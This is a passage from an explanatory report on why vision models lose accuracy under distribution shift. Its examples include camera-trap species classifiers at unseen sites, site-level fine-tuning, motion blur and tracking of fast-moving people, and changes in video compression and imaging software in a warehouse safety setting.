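Such a gap can be misleading if the new sites are harder for any model, because part of the drop would remain even if developers trained on images from those sites. *WILDS* gives the example of wheat fields, where densely packed heads are harder to detect. In iWildCam, the organisers assigned cameras to training and testing at random, so the two groups should be about equally hard, and most of the 16-point gap probably comes from the model's unfamiliarity with the test cameras. The exact figure is less certain because macro-F1 gives rare and common species equal weight, and *Accuracy on the Line* notes that many species have ten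 or fewer test images.

### How a background becomes a shortcut

Training strengthens any feature that predicts the label, even if it's in the background. At a fixed camera, the background can be a strong predictor because it hardly changes and each location has its own mix of species. Suppose 80% of the animals at a camera beside a stream are raccoons. A network that recognises the fallen log in the foreground can label every animal there a raccoon and be right 80% of the time. Testing it on other days at the same camera won't reveal this, because the log is still there. At a new site the log is missing, or a similar one lies on a path that coyotes use and can lead the network to label them raccoons.

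The cropping experiment in the table only partly tests this explanation, because cropping also shows the animal at a larger size, which helps at both new and familiar cameras. Removing most of the background cut the error at new cameras from 41.0% to 19.6%, but the error at familiar cameras fell by a slightly larger proportion, so the ratio between the two rose from 2.2 to 2.4. Background also cannot explain every error at a new camera. In one example from Beery and colleagues, the network labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84.

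A model moved to another region faces unfamiliar species as well as unfamiliar backgrounds. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, reported that accuracy in new regions sometimes "falls off catastrophically". They proposed using a general animal detector with a classifier that each project trains on a smaller set of local images. Their detector, MegaDetector, is now the standard first stage in wildlife projects.

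### Random test images and unseen sites

Because a fixed camera's background stays the same, a model's published score depends heavily on how its developers divide the images. Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026) released a detector for British mammals and birds in *Democratising Camera Trap AI*. They split 48,165 labelled objects into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, keeping class proportions the same in each set but ignoring which site an image came from. The detector scored an mAP@0.5 of 0.984 on the validation images. Fergus and colleagues say these images come from the same sites and cameras as the training images, and they leave testing at new sites to future work.

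Splitting images into training and test sets without regard to site inflates test accuracy especially for camera traps. One passing fox can trigger several nearly identical frames, and if some go into the training set and others into the test set, the model is tested on images almost identical to ones it was trained on.

Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, then tested a different British system, DeepFaune-UK, at other sites. It uses MegaDetector to find animals and a fine-tuned classifier to name them. For the first test, Fergus grouped near-duplicate images and assigned each whole group to training, validation or testing. This kept near-duplicate images of an animal from appearing in both the training and held-out data, but 16–18% of the held-out images still shared a camera view, and so a background, with a training image. The classifier's macro-F1 on the test crops was 0.991.

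The second test used 20,212 images from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project. DeepFaune-UK labelled 88.8% of them correctly. Its macro-F1 was 0.85 when either squirrel label was accepted for both squirrel species, and 0.78 when the label had to name the exact species. The lower figure exaggerates the fall because two of the 14 species, red squirrel and muntjac, had only three images each and scored zero. The average over the other 12 is about 0.91. Unlike the first test, the second also includes the detector's mistakes. For example, the system reported an animal in 848 of 2,857 empty images.

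Fergus found that 1,039 of the original 21,640 MammalWeb images were exact copies of images in the training archive and removed every sequence that contained one. Accuracy was about 90% on a smaller set from contributors with no known overlap, so there is no sign that shared sites had inflated the main result. Training on more images from the archive did not help at other sites. A classifier trained on 4,270 crops reached a macro-F1 of 0.838 on the MammalWeb images, and one trained on 42,719 reached 0.839.

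Overall accuracy can hide a failure on a species with few images. At its training sites, DeepFaune-UK separated red from grey squirrels almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.99 for each. In the MammalWeb data, it labelled all three images of red squirrels as grey. The three images come from one sequence, so they are closer to one failure than to three and cannot be used to estimate an error rate. These errors lower overall accuracy by only 0.015 percentage points, but they matter for a trap meant to catch invasive greys and spare protected reds.

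### One model at 546 cameras

*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much accuracy varies between individual sites. Its benchmark, StreamTrap, covers 546 cameras from 17 datasets, each with more than 1,000 images over at least six months. MegaDetector crops the animals out of the images. BioCLIP 2, a model pretrained on biological images and text, then matches each crop to the closest name among the species expected at that camera, so it needs no training images from the site. The score is the average of the accuracies for each species, so common animals don't dominate it.

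Without adaptation, BioCLIP 2 averaged 84.3% accuracy. It exceeded 90% at 161 cameras and scored between 50% and 80% at 162 others. Someone installing it at a new site could not tell from the average which group that site would fall into. The model's average confidence correlated moderately with accuracy, but many cameras departed from the pattern, so confidence was not a reliable guide either.

These figures are probably optimistic for a complete system. Jeon and colleagues kept only images in which MegaDetector found an animal with a confidence above 0.8, so animals it missed do not count as errors. They also excluded species with fewer than ten images in a time interval from the main test.

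### Adapting to the past and testing on the future

When a model starts at 60% accuracy at a site, fine-tuning it on the site's own images is a natural next step. To test this, Jeon and colleagues divided each camera's record into 30-day intervals, merging intervals with fewer than 200 images into their neighbours. At each step they fine-tuned the model on all labelled training images up to that point and tested it on the next interval. They tabulate results for 20 cameras chosen to cover the range of starting accuracies.

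| Method | Average accuracy | Lowest camera | Highest camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without adaptation | 75.8% | 55.8% | 97.7% |
| Naive fine-tuning on past images | 53.2% | 11.4% | 77.1% |
| Improved recipe on past images | 82.2% | 70.1% | 98.7% |
| Improved recipe on images from all intervals | 90.4% | 82.0% | 98.7% |

Naive fine-tuning lowered accuracy at every one of the 20 cameras. At the worst of them it fell from 66.0% to 11.4%.

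One cause is that a camera photographs only the animals that pass it, and some species pass far more often than others. On average, the two most common species supplied about 71% of a camera's images, while the two rarest had about 49 images between them. A model trained on such data is biased towards the common species, which lowers its score sharply when every species counts equally. At a site with ten species, a model that recognised only the two common ones could label 71% of the images correctly and still score 20%. Staff who judged the model by the share of images labelled correctly might therefore have noticed little of the collapse.

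The other cause is change over time in vegetation, light, weather and the animals that pass. Jeon and colleagues measure the change in species by comparing each interval with the next. They add up the absolute changes in each species' share of the images, then average these totals over all pairs of consecutive intervals. Half of this value is the average share of images that would have to show a different species for one interval to match the next. Two of their example cameras have values of 0.12 and 0.77, so on average about 6% of the species mix changed between intervals at one and 39% at the other.

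The imbalance hurts performance even without the change over time. When Jeon and colleagues naively fine-tuned a model on images from every interval, including the intervals it would be tested on, it still did worse than the unadapted model at 214 of the 546 cameras.

The improved recipe corrects the training loss for how common each species is and trains only a small set of added weights. In a separate test on 20 cameras with training images from all intervals, each change alone moved average accuracy by less than one percentage point, but together they raised it from 85.9% to 90.3%. With only past images to train on, the recipe helped most at the cameras that had started with the lowest accuracy, with gains of up to 27 points. It lowered accuracy at five of the 20 tabulated cameras by 1.0 to 6.7 points, and four of those five had started above 84%.

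The rest of the gap, from 82.2% to 90.4%, is roughly the accuracy lost by not having images of the future. Another experiment shows how that loss depends on the length of the record. At eight cameras with more than a year of images, Jeon and colleagues stopped adapting the model partway through and tested the frozen model on the intervals that followed. The unadapted model scored 76.2%, compared with 73.1% for a model trained on the first quarter of the intervals, 77.8% for one trained on half, and 82.7% for one trained on three quarters. The later figures cover fewer intervals, so the rise may not come entirely from the extra training. But the first quarter of the record was evidently a poor sample of the rest.

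Sometimes an older version of the model worked better on the next interval than the newest one, as expected if conditions return with the seasons. On another 50 cameras, Jeon and colleagues raised the average from 79.8% to 86.1% by choosing the best past or current version for each coming interval. No site could do this in practice, because they chose using future labels.

Accuracy fell when the team put rare species back into the test at ten randomly chosen cameras. The unadapted model's score dropped from 82.5% to 73.1%. The model trained with the improved recipe on every interval dropped from 88.3% to 66.8%, going from the best score to the worst. The largest failures on ordinary species had a similar cause. At six cameras, the recipe lost more than ten points even with training images from all intervals. The team traced these losses to differences between the training and test images,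 such as one set being mostly daytime pictures and the other mostly night-time.

### Names, prompts and a different patient population

The accuracy of a model like BioCLIP 2 also depends on the list of class names supplied as text at each site. Jeon and colleagues kept the weights and images the same but replaced the list of expected local species at ten cameras with all 1,096 classes in the benchmark, and the unadapted model's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 37.8%.

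Hospitals face a related problem when they use one model for different groups of patients. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Fay, Delbrouck and colleagues (2026) tested how well MedImageInsight, a pretrained model that compares medical images with text, recognised pneumonia on chest X-rays of adults and children. On datasets similar to the model's training data, rewording the text changed the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between predicted and true labels, by up to 46%. The share of pneumonia cases that the model found varied by up to 56%.

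Fay and colleagues reduced this dependence by combining several text and image representations. With few local training images, the combination beat fine-tuning and other trained alternatives by up to 43% for adults and 35% for children on the same coefficient. A hospital that copies the weights but writes its own prompt therefore cannot assume it will get the accuracy measured elsewhere. Even with the original prompt, a children's hospital would need to test the model on its own patients.

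### Larger pretrained models

Average accuracy has improved since 2018, when networks were small. On StreamTrap, BioCLIP 2 reaches 84.3%, compared with 72.3% for CLIP, an older general-purpose model. It is reasonable to ask whether better pretraining has solved the problem.

Some recent results also show little variation between places. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested an African system that combines MegaDetector with a classifier built on DINOv3, a large pretrained backbone. The test images came from three projects that had contributed no training data. Accuracy was 91.3% in the Namibian desert, 89.4% on the Kenyan savanna and 89.7% in Malawian woodland.

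These are averages over many cameras, and although StreamTrap's average was respectable, 162 sites were below 80%. Other current models also did much worse on the same African images. SpeciesNet, a global model trained on more than 65 million images, named the right species in 53.0% of images overall and 34.2% in Malawi. Much of that loss came from labels that were correct but broader, which it often gave, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Two detectors that find and name animals in a single step reached 55.6% and 54.7%, and they found no animal in about a quarter of the images, compared with 1.6% for the two-stage system.

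Fergus attributes the difference to the two-stage design, since all three regional systems learned from the same African dataset. The comparison is not quite equal, because the two-stage system also benefits from MegaDetector's training on millions of images from many projects, and the variety of that training may matter as much as the design. The choice of system has consequences for a Kenyan project that uses one of the single-step detectors to open a water valve when an elephant appears. If the detector misses the elephant, the valve stays shut.

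In Japan, a stronger backbone raised accuracy at all three sites, but accuracy still differed between them. *SATOYAMACT* (Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues, 2026) trained models on images from two regions and tested them on the third. With features from BioCLIP, the predecessor of BioCLIP 2, a simple classifier scored 83.9% in Mie, 81.6% in Shizuoka and 59.3% in Wakayama. With features from DINOv2, a general-purpose backbone, it scored 97.5%, 95.5% and 80.3%. Wakayama gained the most but was still 16 points below the average of the other two. Across four combinations of backbone and training method, this gap ranged from 16 to 27 points.

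Much of this gap seems to come from a lack of local examples, at least for a network that can adjust all its weights, although Inoshita and colleagues describe it as inherent in the data. After full fine-tuning on the other two regions, a network scored 72.5% in Wakayama. When they instead fine-tuned it on some of Wakayama's camera positions and tested it on one they had left out, it scored between 78.4% and 97.5%, so accuracy still varied by 19 points between positions in the same region.

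Confidence scores identified some but not all of the errors in Wakayama. The BioCLIP-based classifier was 59.3% accurate there on all images and 81.5% accurate on the half it was most confident about. But it labelled some hares, wild boar and raccoon dogs as sika deer with a confidence of 0.97 to 0.99, high enough to pass almost any threshold.

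## How fast motion breaks a detector

The camera-trap studies mostly measured how far accuracy fell without isolating a cause. When fast motion is the cause, an engineer can trace the failure step by step from the shutter to the alarm. A fast-moving object blurs within each frame, which weakens its features and can push its confidence score below the threshold. The object also moves farther between frames, so tracking software may lose it.

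### Blur within a frame

A camera collects light for a short time, called the exposure, to make each frame. Anything that moves during the exposure leaves a smear:

$$\text{blur length}=\text{image speed}\times\text{exposure time}$$

An object's speed in the image, in pixels per second, depends on its real speed, its direction and its distance from the camera. Suppose a runner crosses a frame 1,920 pixels wide in 1.6 seconds, which is 1,200 pixels per second. An exposure of 1/100 of a second blurs the runner by 12 pixels, and one of 1/30 of a second by 40. Someone walking at a quarter of that speed would blur by 3 and 10 pixels at the same exposures.

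Most cameras set the exposure automatically. Feng and Zhou (2026) explain in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* that a camera in low light raises its gain and lengthens its exposure, so moving workers blur. A running worker who looks fairly sharp at noon can be badly blurred at night.

Blur averages the image along the direction of movement. If a runner's forearm is 15 pixels wide, a 12-pixel blur softens its edges but leaves a thin core at full contrast. With a 40-pixel blur, the arm covers any one pixel for at most 15/40 of the exposure, so its contrast with the background drops to at most 38% of its original value, and the arm's image spreads over 55 pixels.

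### From weak features to a silent miss

The backbone builds its features from edges and textures, which blur weakens. Sayed and Brostow (2020) point out in *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* that motion blur removes more detail in one direction than in the other, an imbalance that standard networks are not designed for. They also note that COCO contains very few blurred images, so a detector that starts from a COCO checkpoint has had little training on blurred people.

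Weaker features usually lower the confidence score. Once the score is below the threshold, the software gives the same output as it would for an empty aisle.

Later frames may make up for the miss. At 30 frames per second, the runner appears in about 48 frames. If the detector had a 10% chance of finding the runner in each frame, independently, it would have a 99% chance of finding the runner at least once. But many systems wait for several detections in a row to avoid false alarms, and the chance of three in a row is only about 4%. The frames are also not independent. The runner's speed, clothing and lighting hardly change in 1.6 seconds, so a detector that misses the runner in one frame will probably miss the runner in the next.

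### Detection rates by speed

Feng and Zhou measured the effect on real driving video by comparing a detector trained on ordinary colour frames with one that used an event camera. Each pixel in an event camera reports changes in brightness as they happen, with no fixed exposure, so the camera largely avoids motion blur. An object counted as found if a box of the right class had confidence of at least 0.3 and IoU of at least 0.5. The table gives the share of medium-size objects found, where "fast" means more than 20 pixels per frame, or about 600 pixels per second. The runner in the example moves at twice that speed.

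| Light | Ordinary camera, nearly still | Ordinary camera, fast | Event camera, nearly still | Event camera, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43% | 19% | 66% | 60% |
| Good | about 77% | 11% | 83% | 39% |

In low light, the event-based detector found fast objects almost as often as slow ones, so most of the ordinary detector's loss probably comes from how its camera records motion. In good light, something besides blur must also contribute, because the event-based detector lost 44 points there too. That result is based on only 114 fast objects. The speeds also include the movement of the car that carried the cameras.

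A regression on objects of all sizes gave a similar result. With size and brightness held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in log speed cut the odds of detection by about 45% for the ordinary camera and 30% for the event camera.

Missing fast objects would barely lower a detector's overall score. The median object moved 4.5 pixels per frame, and only 6.8% moved more than 20. A detector that missed every object above 20 pixels per frame would therefore lose less than seven percentage points of its overall detection rate.

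### Removing blur and training on it

In an older study of remedies, Sayed and Brostow (2020) tested a standard detector trained on COCO on photographs they had blurred by simulating a shaking camera. They varied the exposure in five steps, each a fraction of the full camera path. The scores are mAP@0.5, in percent.

| Method | Sharp | 1/25 | 1/10 | 1/5 | 1/2 | Full path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
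| Original detector | 58.5 | 51.0 | 32.6 | 15.8 | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| Deblur, then original detector | 55.5 | 49.2 | 42.1 | 30.3 | 12.7 | 6.3 |
| One detector trained on blur | 56.5 | 54.9 | 52.4 | 46.9 | 37.6 | 31.4 |
| Specialists trained on blur | 58.6 | 56.6 | 53.8 | 47.7 | 40.2 | 35.9 |

Deblurring images with a separate network improved detection at medium exposures, slightly worsened it on sharp images and did little for the worst blur. One reason is that many different sharp scenes can produce nearly the same smear, so the network has to guess the missing detail. Its output is also a new kind of image for the detector, and developers usually design deblurring to make images look good to people. Deblurring was also slow, by a factor of 12 in this experiment, so a robot would need a heavily optimised version to use it in real time.

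Two general-purpose remedies also helped little at the longest exposure, where the original detector scored 4.6. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of altered images, scored 8.2, and adjusting the network's internal normalisation to each test image gave 4.4. Shrinking the image along the direction of blur worked about as well as ordinary training on blur.

Correcting the training labels mattered more. A runner 60 pixels wide with 40 pixels of blur covers 100 pixels, so a box drawn for the sharp runner has an IoU of 0.6 with the smear. If the label marks the runner's position at the start of the exposure, it also sits to one side of the smear. Training with off-centre labels gave 25.7 at the longest exposure, compared with 31.4 when Sayed and Brostow centred them. They also trained detectors to box the whole smear. When scored against these larger boxes, the best of these systems reached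 43.8 and the original detector reached 5.2.

The specialists in the table are four detectors, each trained for a different range of blur, with a small network that chooses between them. They did best at every exposure, but still lost more than a third of their sharp-image accuracy under the worst blur. The same simulator produced both the training blur and the test blur, which makes the test easier than a new site would be.

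On more realistic blur, deblurring gave erratic results. On REDS, a set of blurred frames made from high-frame-rate video, it raised the original detector's score from 24.4 to 31.8, slightly above the specialists' 31.5. It made almost no difference on RealBlur, photographed with paired cameras, where the specialists raised the score from 29.0 to 35.3. On GOPRO, also made from high-frame-rate video, deblurring cut the score from 19.6 to 2.2. It lowered the score nearly as much on GOPRO's sharp frames, but it helped on a second set that Sayed and Brostow made from the same footage, so the way they prepared the first set may partly explain the drop. The reference boxes for all these images came from a stronger detector run on the sharp versions and were not drawn by hand.

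These results all concern blur from camera movement, which smears the whole frame. A fixed warehouse camera records a blurred runner against a sharp background, so the percentages do not apply directly.

### Later blur tests and a robot that shakes its own camera

More recent tests differ on how much blur matters, mainly because they apply different amounts of it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) cites an experiment by Munir and colleagues in which heavy motion blur cut a drone detector's mAP@0.5 from 95.6 to 21.9, while the blur in *Robust Onion* (2026) was too mild to have much effect. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), Becker, Weiss and colleagues compared two widely used sets of image corruptions, both with five levels of "motion blur". At level 3, one set changed the photographs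 about two and a half times as much as the other, according to a learned measure of visual difference. They also warn that a detector robust to one kind of blur may fail on another. A supplier's statement that a detector "passed motion blur at level 3" therefore means little without the blur length in pixels.

Blur also affects systems that act on what they detect. In *E-VLA* (2026), a robot arm guided by ordinary images completed a pick-and-place task every time with a 100-millisecond exposure, 40% of the time at 300 milliseconds and never at one second. The model had never trained on blurred images. However, the experimenters changed the lighting along with the exposure, and the exposures were far longer than a normal video camera's.

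Peng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LOVON*, tested the detector YOLO-11 on a legged robot. They commanded the robot to approach a backpack, a chair or a person at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 metres per second while its camera took about 15 frames per second. The target stayed in view throughout, yet YOLO-11 failed to recognise it in many frames while the robot was in its "running" state. Even the top speed is slower than a normal human walk, but the robot's gait shook the camera, and shaking can make the image move quickly even when the robot moves slowly.

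To fix this, they measured the sharpness of each frame and replaced any blurred frame with the last clear one. They used the variance of the Laplacian, a filter that responds strongly to edges, so a low variance suggests blur. Replacing blurred frames and smoothing the confidence scores together raised the share of usable frames by 25%. When the target was a backpack six metres away, the blur filter cut the average search from 83 to 33 seconds. It made no difference when the target was a person, who was easier to detect (about 26 seconds either way).

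This remedy suits a robot looking for a stationary backpack, but could be dangerous in the warehouse, because the last clear frame before a runner enters shows an empty aisle. The filter might not even detect the runner's blur, since most of a fixed camera's picture stays sharp.

### Displacement between frames

Many video systems also use a tracker, software that links the boxes in successive frames into a track for each object. A simple tracker links two boxes if their IoU is high enough. When a box of width $w$ moves sideways by $d$ pixels without changing size, the IoU between its old and new positions is

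$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{w-d}{w+d}\qquad(d\le w)$$

The displacement $d$ is the image speed divided by the frame rate. For boxes 60 pixels wide, the runner and the walker from the earlier example give these figures:

| Frames per second | Walker moves | Walker's IoU | Runner moves | Runner's IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 pixels | 0.85 | 20 pixels | 0.50 |
| 30 | 10 pixels | 0.71 | 40 pixels | 0.20 |
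| 15 | 20 pixels | 0.50 | 80 pixels | 0 |

A tracker that requires an IoU of 0.3 follows the walker at all three frame rates. It follows the runner at 60 frames per second but loses the runner at 30, even if the detector draws a perfect box every time. *Observation-Centric SORT* (2022) reports this weakness in tests on cars, and *BeeWhere* (2026) describes it for bumble bees filmed at 4.5 frames per second.

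Raising the frame rate reduces displacement between frames, but it reduces blur only if the exposure also gets shorter. Shortening the exposure reduces blur but not displacement, and it makes the image darker or noisier.

### Trackers that predict motion

Better trackers predict where each object will be and compare the new box with that prediction. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016), known as SORT, assumes that each object keeps its current velocity. Once SORT has estimated that the runner moves 40 pixels per frame, its predicted box lands on the runner and the IoU is close to 1.

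But SORT starts each new track with a velocity of zero. When the runner first appears, the tracker predicts the same position for the next frame, and the IoU with the new detection is 0.2. If the minimum is 0.3, the tracker rejects the match and starts another track, again with zero velocity. Some trackers, including the one in *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026), confirm a track only after several successful matches in a row and delete an unconfirmed track the first time a match fails. If such a tracker matched by IoU alone, it could start and delete a track in every frame until the runner left, and an alarm that needs a confirmed track would never sound.

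Acceleration causes a similar problem, which missed detections make worse. Suppose the tracker is following a worker who moves at 10 pixels per frame and suddenly speeds up to 40. In the next frame, the prediction is 30 pixels off and the IoU is 0.33, just enough for a match. If blur makes the detector miss the worker in that frame, the prediction is 60 pixels off in the following one, so the boxes no longer overlap and the tracker loses the worker.

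Singh, Gottumukkala and Maida (2025), in *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods*, tested five motion-predicting trackers on a racquetball and saw both problems. Average position errors over four short scenes ranged from 31 pixels for the best tracker to 145 for the worst. The trackers failed when the ball changed direction, and often when the detector missed it. A bouncing ball is an extreme case, but *ARC-SORT* (2026) notes that athletes who sprint and change direction also violate the constant-velocity assumption.

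Some trackers reduce these failures by keeping low-scoring boxes and using them to continue existing tracks. A runner whose box scores 0.2 can then still be tracked, if the software has not already discarded the box. *GTATrack* (2026) describes a method for sports video that drops prediction, enlarges the boxes before matching them and also compares the players' appearance. Doubling the runner's box to 120 pixels raises the IoU at 30 frames per second from 0.2 to 0.5. Larger boxes also overlap more with neighbouring people, so in a crowd the tracker has to rely more on appearance.

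### What frame-rate tests on slow objects miss

A site with many cameras may lower the frame rate to save bandwidth. Anderson, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking*, tested how far the frame rate can drop, using synthetic warehouse video. Their model combines views from several cameras, estimates each object's velocity and projects its position forward in three dimensions. They removed frames from video shot at 30 frames per second and scored every version on the same 300 moments.

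| Frames per second | Detection accuracy | Association accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42.7% | 43.1% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| 2 | 43.1% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 42.4% | 27.8% |

Association accuracy, which measures how well the tracker keeps each object's identity over time, held steady down to 3 frames per second. Below that, it fell sharply, but only for the more mobile classes, such as people and transport robots. Detection hardly changed, as one would expect, because removing frames does not blur the ones that remain.

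A good tracker can evidently work at a much lower frame rate than the simple IoU example suggests, and very high frame rates can add little accuracy. In *MaST* (2026), going from 30 to 240 frames per second raised one small tracker's accuracy score by 2.5 points and another's by 0.7.

The safe frame rate depends on how fast things move. If tracking fails when a person moves too far between frames, someone moving four times as fast needs about four times the frame rate, so a minimum of 3 frames per second for walkers becomes roughly 12 for runners. This estimate ignores velocity prediction, which would help with a steady run. A manager who chose 3 frames per second after testing on ordinary footage would see no loss of tracking until somebody ran.

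### Why people run

Warehouses commonly forbid running, and staff rarely need to run. People run when a load is falling, a colleague is hurt or a forklift is coming at them. Such events are rare because the site is normally safe, but a person the detector misses is most likely to be injured during one of them.

In an emergency, smoke or a lighting failure can darken the scene, so the camera lengthens its exposure just as people start to run. Their rapid movement also gives the video encoder more to compress. Blur is also worst at night, when highway work zones are more hazardous than by day, according to an analysis of fatal crashes that Feng and Zhou cite.

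A miss rate averaged over all frames can be much lower than the miss rate in the frames where the invented warehouse's signal is needed to prevent a collision. Suppose half of those frames show a runner and half show a walker. With the earlier miss rates of 2% for walkers and 90% for runners, the detector misses 46% of the people in those frames, compared with 2.09% overall.

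## A change of video format or imaging software

The second failure in the warehouse example followed a change of video recorder, although nothing unusual was in front of the camera. An acquisition shift like this can affect every frame as soon as the new recorder is installed, and staff watching the monitors may see no difference.

### What the equipment does to the pixels

A codec is a method of compressing video for storage and decompressing it for playback. H.264 is still one of the most widely used, and H.265 is its successor. Both divide a frame into blocks, predict each block from already stored pixels, and keep only the difference between the prediction and the real block. They express this difference as a set of coarse and fine patterns and round off the strength of each one. If the edge of a grey sleeve against a grey wall has a strength of 7, an encoder that rounds to multiples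 of 4 stores it as 8, but one that rounds to multiples of 20 stores it as 0, and the edge disappears. The second encoder still stores the edge of a bright safety vest, with a strength of 85, as 80.

Viewers rarely notice the lost detail because engineers designed codecs around human sight. Baid, James and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, point out that most codecs still serve human viewers better than they serve software. The survey *Compressed Video Quality Enhancement* (2025) reports that codecs also differ in the types and levels of distortion they introduce. Two recordings that look equally good to a person may therefore not work equally well for a detector.

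The compression level can change without new equipment. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025), software that streamed video from a car cut its target bitrate from 40 to 15 megabits per second when the network became congested, and the frame rate fell too. A wireless warehouse camera could also lower its bitrate whenever the network is busy.

Most video also stores colour more coarsely than brightness. In a common format, each two-by-two block of pixels has four brightness values but only one pair of colour values. People are less sensitive to fine detail in colour, so the picture looks complete to them. But a distant worker's red cap that is three pixels wide takes on some of the colour of the wall behind it.

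Resizing removes more detail. A detector that takes images 544 pixels wide shrinks a 1,920-pixel-wide frame to 28% of its width, so a person 40 pixels tall becomes 11 pixels tall. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies single pixels and can skip a thin line, while bilinear resizing averages neighbouring pixels and blurs the line. The operator watches the full-size video and never sees the resized frames.

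Some older equipment uses interlaced video, which captures the odd rows of a frame and then, a fiftieth or sixtieth of a second later, the even rows. A person standing still looks normal, but if a runner moves 20 pixels between the two captures, alternate rows of the body are 20 pixels apart and the outline looks like a comb. Video players usually merge the two halves before showing them, but detection software that reads the raw frames receives the distorted outline.

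Recorders also use two scales for brightness. The full scale runs from 0 to 255, while the limited scale puts black at 16 and white at 235. If a new recorder uses the limited scale and the detection software assumes the full one, black turns dark grey and contrast drops to 219/255, or 86%. The opposite mistake does more harm at night, because the software stretches the values and turns everything below 16 into the same black, so a dark jacket in shadow can vanish. A video player normally reads the correct scale from a label in the file, so the operator sees nothing wrong.

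The camera processes the image before any of this happens. It balances the colours, sharpens edges, brightens shadows and often reduces noise by averaging successive frames, which cleans up a still background but leaves a faint trail behind anyone who moves. Manufacturers usually choose these settings to make the picture look better, and a firmware update can change all of them.

*SysNoise* (2023) measured several such differences by training models with one set of software tools and testing them with another. One detector had an mAP of 37.4 on COCO. Using a different program to decode the image files made almost no difference, and converting the colours to a video format and back lowered mAP by 0.1 points. A different resizing method lowered it by 1.1 points on average and 3.2 at worst. When the test also changed how the chip calculated the network's layers and final boxes, mAP fell by a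 total of 10.7 points. A site that moves its detector from a server to a small computer beside the recorder may change several of these at once.

Training on varied tools helps, at least for classifiers. In *SysNoise*, a network trained with one resizing method scored 76.6% with that method and 72.1% with the worst alternative. A network trained on a random mixture of methods scored between 75.8% and 76.4% with each of the six methods. However, developers can only include methods they know about.

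### How much compression a detector tolerates

In an older study, *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*, O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues (2022) collected 50 day and night surveillance videos from fixed, vehicle-mounted and body-worn cameras. They encoded each video with H.264 at five settings of the constant rate factor (CRF), where a higher number means stronger compression. They then used YOLOv5, a popular detector, to find people, bikes and vehicles in 5,790 labelled frames. The quality score in the table is VMAF, which estimates on a scale from 0 to 100 how good a video looks to people.

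| CRF | Megabits per second | Quality score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.32 | 97 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.63 | 88 | 0.90 |
| 37 | 0.34 | 79 | 0.89 |
| 42 | 0.19 | 67 | 0.84 |
| 47 | 0.12 | 53 | 0.76 |

Raising the CRF from 22 to 37 cut the data by 85% with almost no loss in detection. Detection improved slightly at 32, perhaps because the codec removed noise. Beyond 37, detection fell quickly and the further data savings were small in absolute terms. People typically place a quality score of 70 between "fair" and "good", so the video at 42 would still have looked acceptable to many viewers.

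The averages also hide large differences between scenes. At a CRF of 47, detection remained decent in some videos but became poor in others, especially dark or unevenly lit ones. Detection also got worse for small or fast-moving objects. Of the three classes, bikes had the largest drop, possibly because compression easily destroys their thin frames.

O'Byrne and colleagues tried to recover the lost performance by adding 22,571 artificially compressed images to the training data. At the strongest compression, this raised F1 by only about 1%. Training on blurred images had helped Sayed and Brostow's detector far more. One possible reason is that the original YOLOv5 training set already included surveillance-style footage. Another is that strong compression had removed information the detector needed, which more training could not restore.

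The team also found that the original detector could not reliably find objects behind a timestamp or other text on the image, so they added random text to the extra training images. A new recorder that prints the date in a different corner could therefore make the detector miss people it used to detect easily, even though the text would not stop a guard from seeing them.

*UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation* (Rudol, Doherty and colleagues, 2024) compared video codecs by encoding the same 69 minutes of drone video with H.264, H.265 and VP9, at rates from 20 megabits per second down to 0.05. Ten detectors found people about as well at 2.5 megabits per second as at 20, and in many cases at 1. Below that, detection got worse quickly with H.264 and more slowly with VP9 and H.265. Two detectors that shrink every image to 300 by 300 pixels scored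 poorly at every rate, but their scores hardly changed as the rate fell, presumably because resizing had already removed the detail that compression would have.

At the same data rate, H.265 was the safer codec. But buyers often choose it to save storage, since it is meant to give similar visual quality at as little as half the rate, and a site that halves the rate loses some of that advantage. The exact limits will also vary between recorders. Rudol and colleagues used fast encoding settings that give relatively poor quality for the amount of data, and their detectors are now old.

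Baid and colleagues tested how an extra compression step affects a current vision-language model that describes surveillance frames in words. The step replaces unchanged background with a stored copy before ordinary H.265 encoding. On 227 events, the descriptions averaged 4.59 out of 10 both with and without the step. On a second set of 54 clips, the average was 4.31 without the step and 4.26 with it, but scores fell by 1.1 points for fights and rose by 1.0 for people lying on the floor. These differences may be chance, because each category had ten or fewer clips. The researchers work for the company behind the product. They compared two versions of H.265 video, so the result does not cover a switch from another codec.

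How much compression is harmful also depends on the task. Finding the parts of a video that AI has altered relies on faint pixel traces, which even the mild compression of CRF 23 damages. In *VICA* (2026), this compression lowered the overlap between the regions marked as altered and the truly altered regions by 11 to 15 percentage points for two methods and by 28 to 34 for a third. *SynthForensics* (2026) tested 15 models that recognise AI-generated video and found that heavy compression reversed their ranking, because the best models had relied on fine traces that compression destroys, while the weakest used coarser ones that survive. People and vehicles are much larger than such traces, so models that detect them can tolerate more compression. Even so, a buyer who compares detectors on clean footage may choose one that does worse than its rivals on the site's own recordings.

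### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

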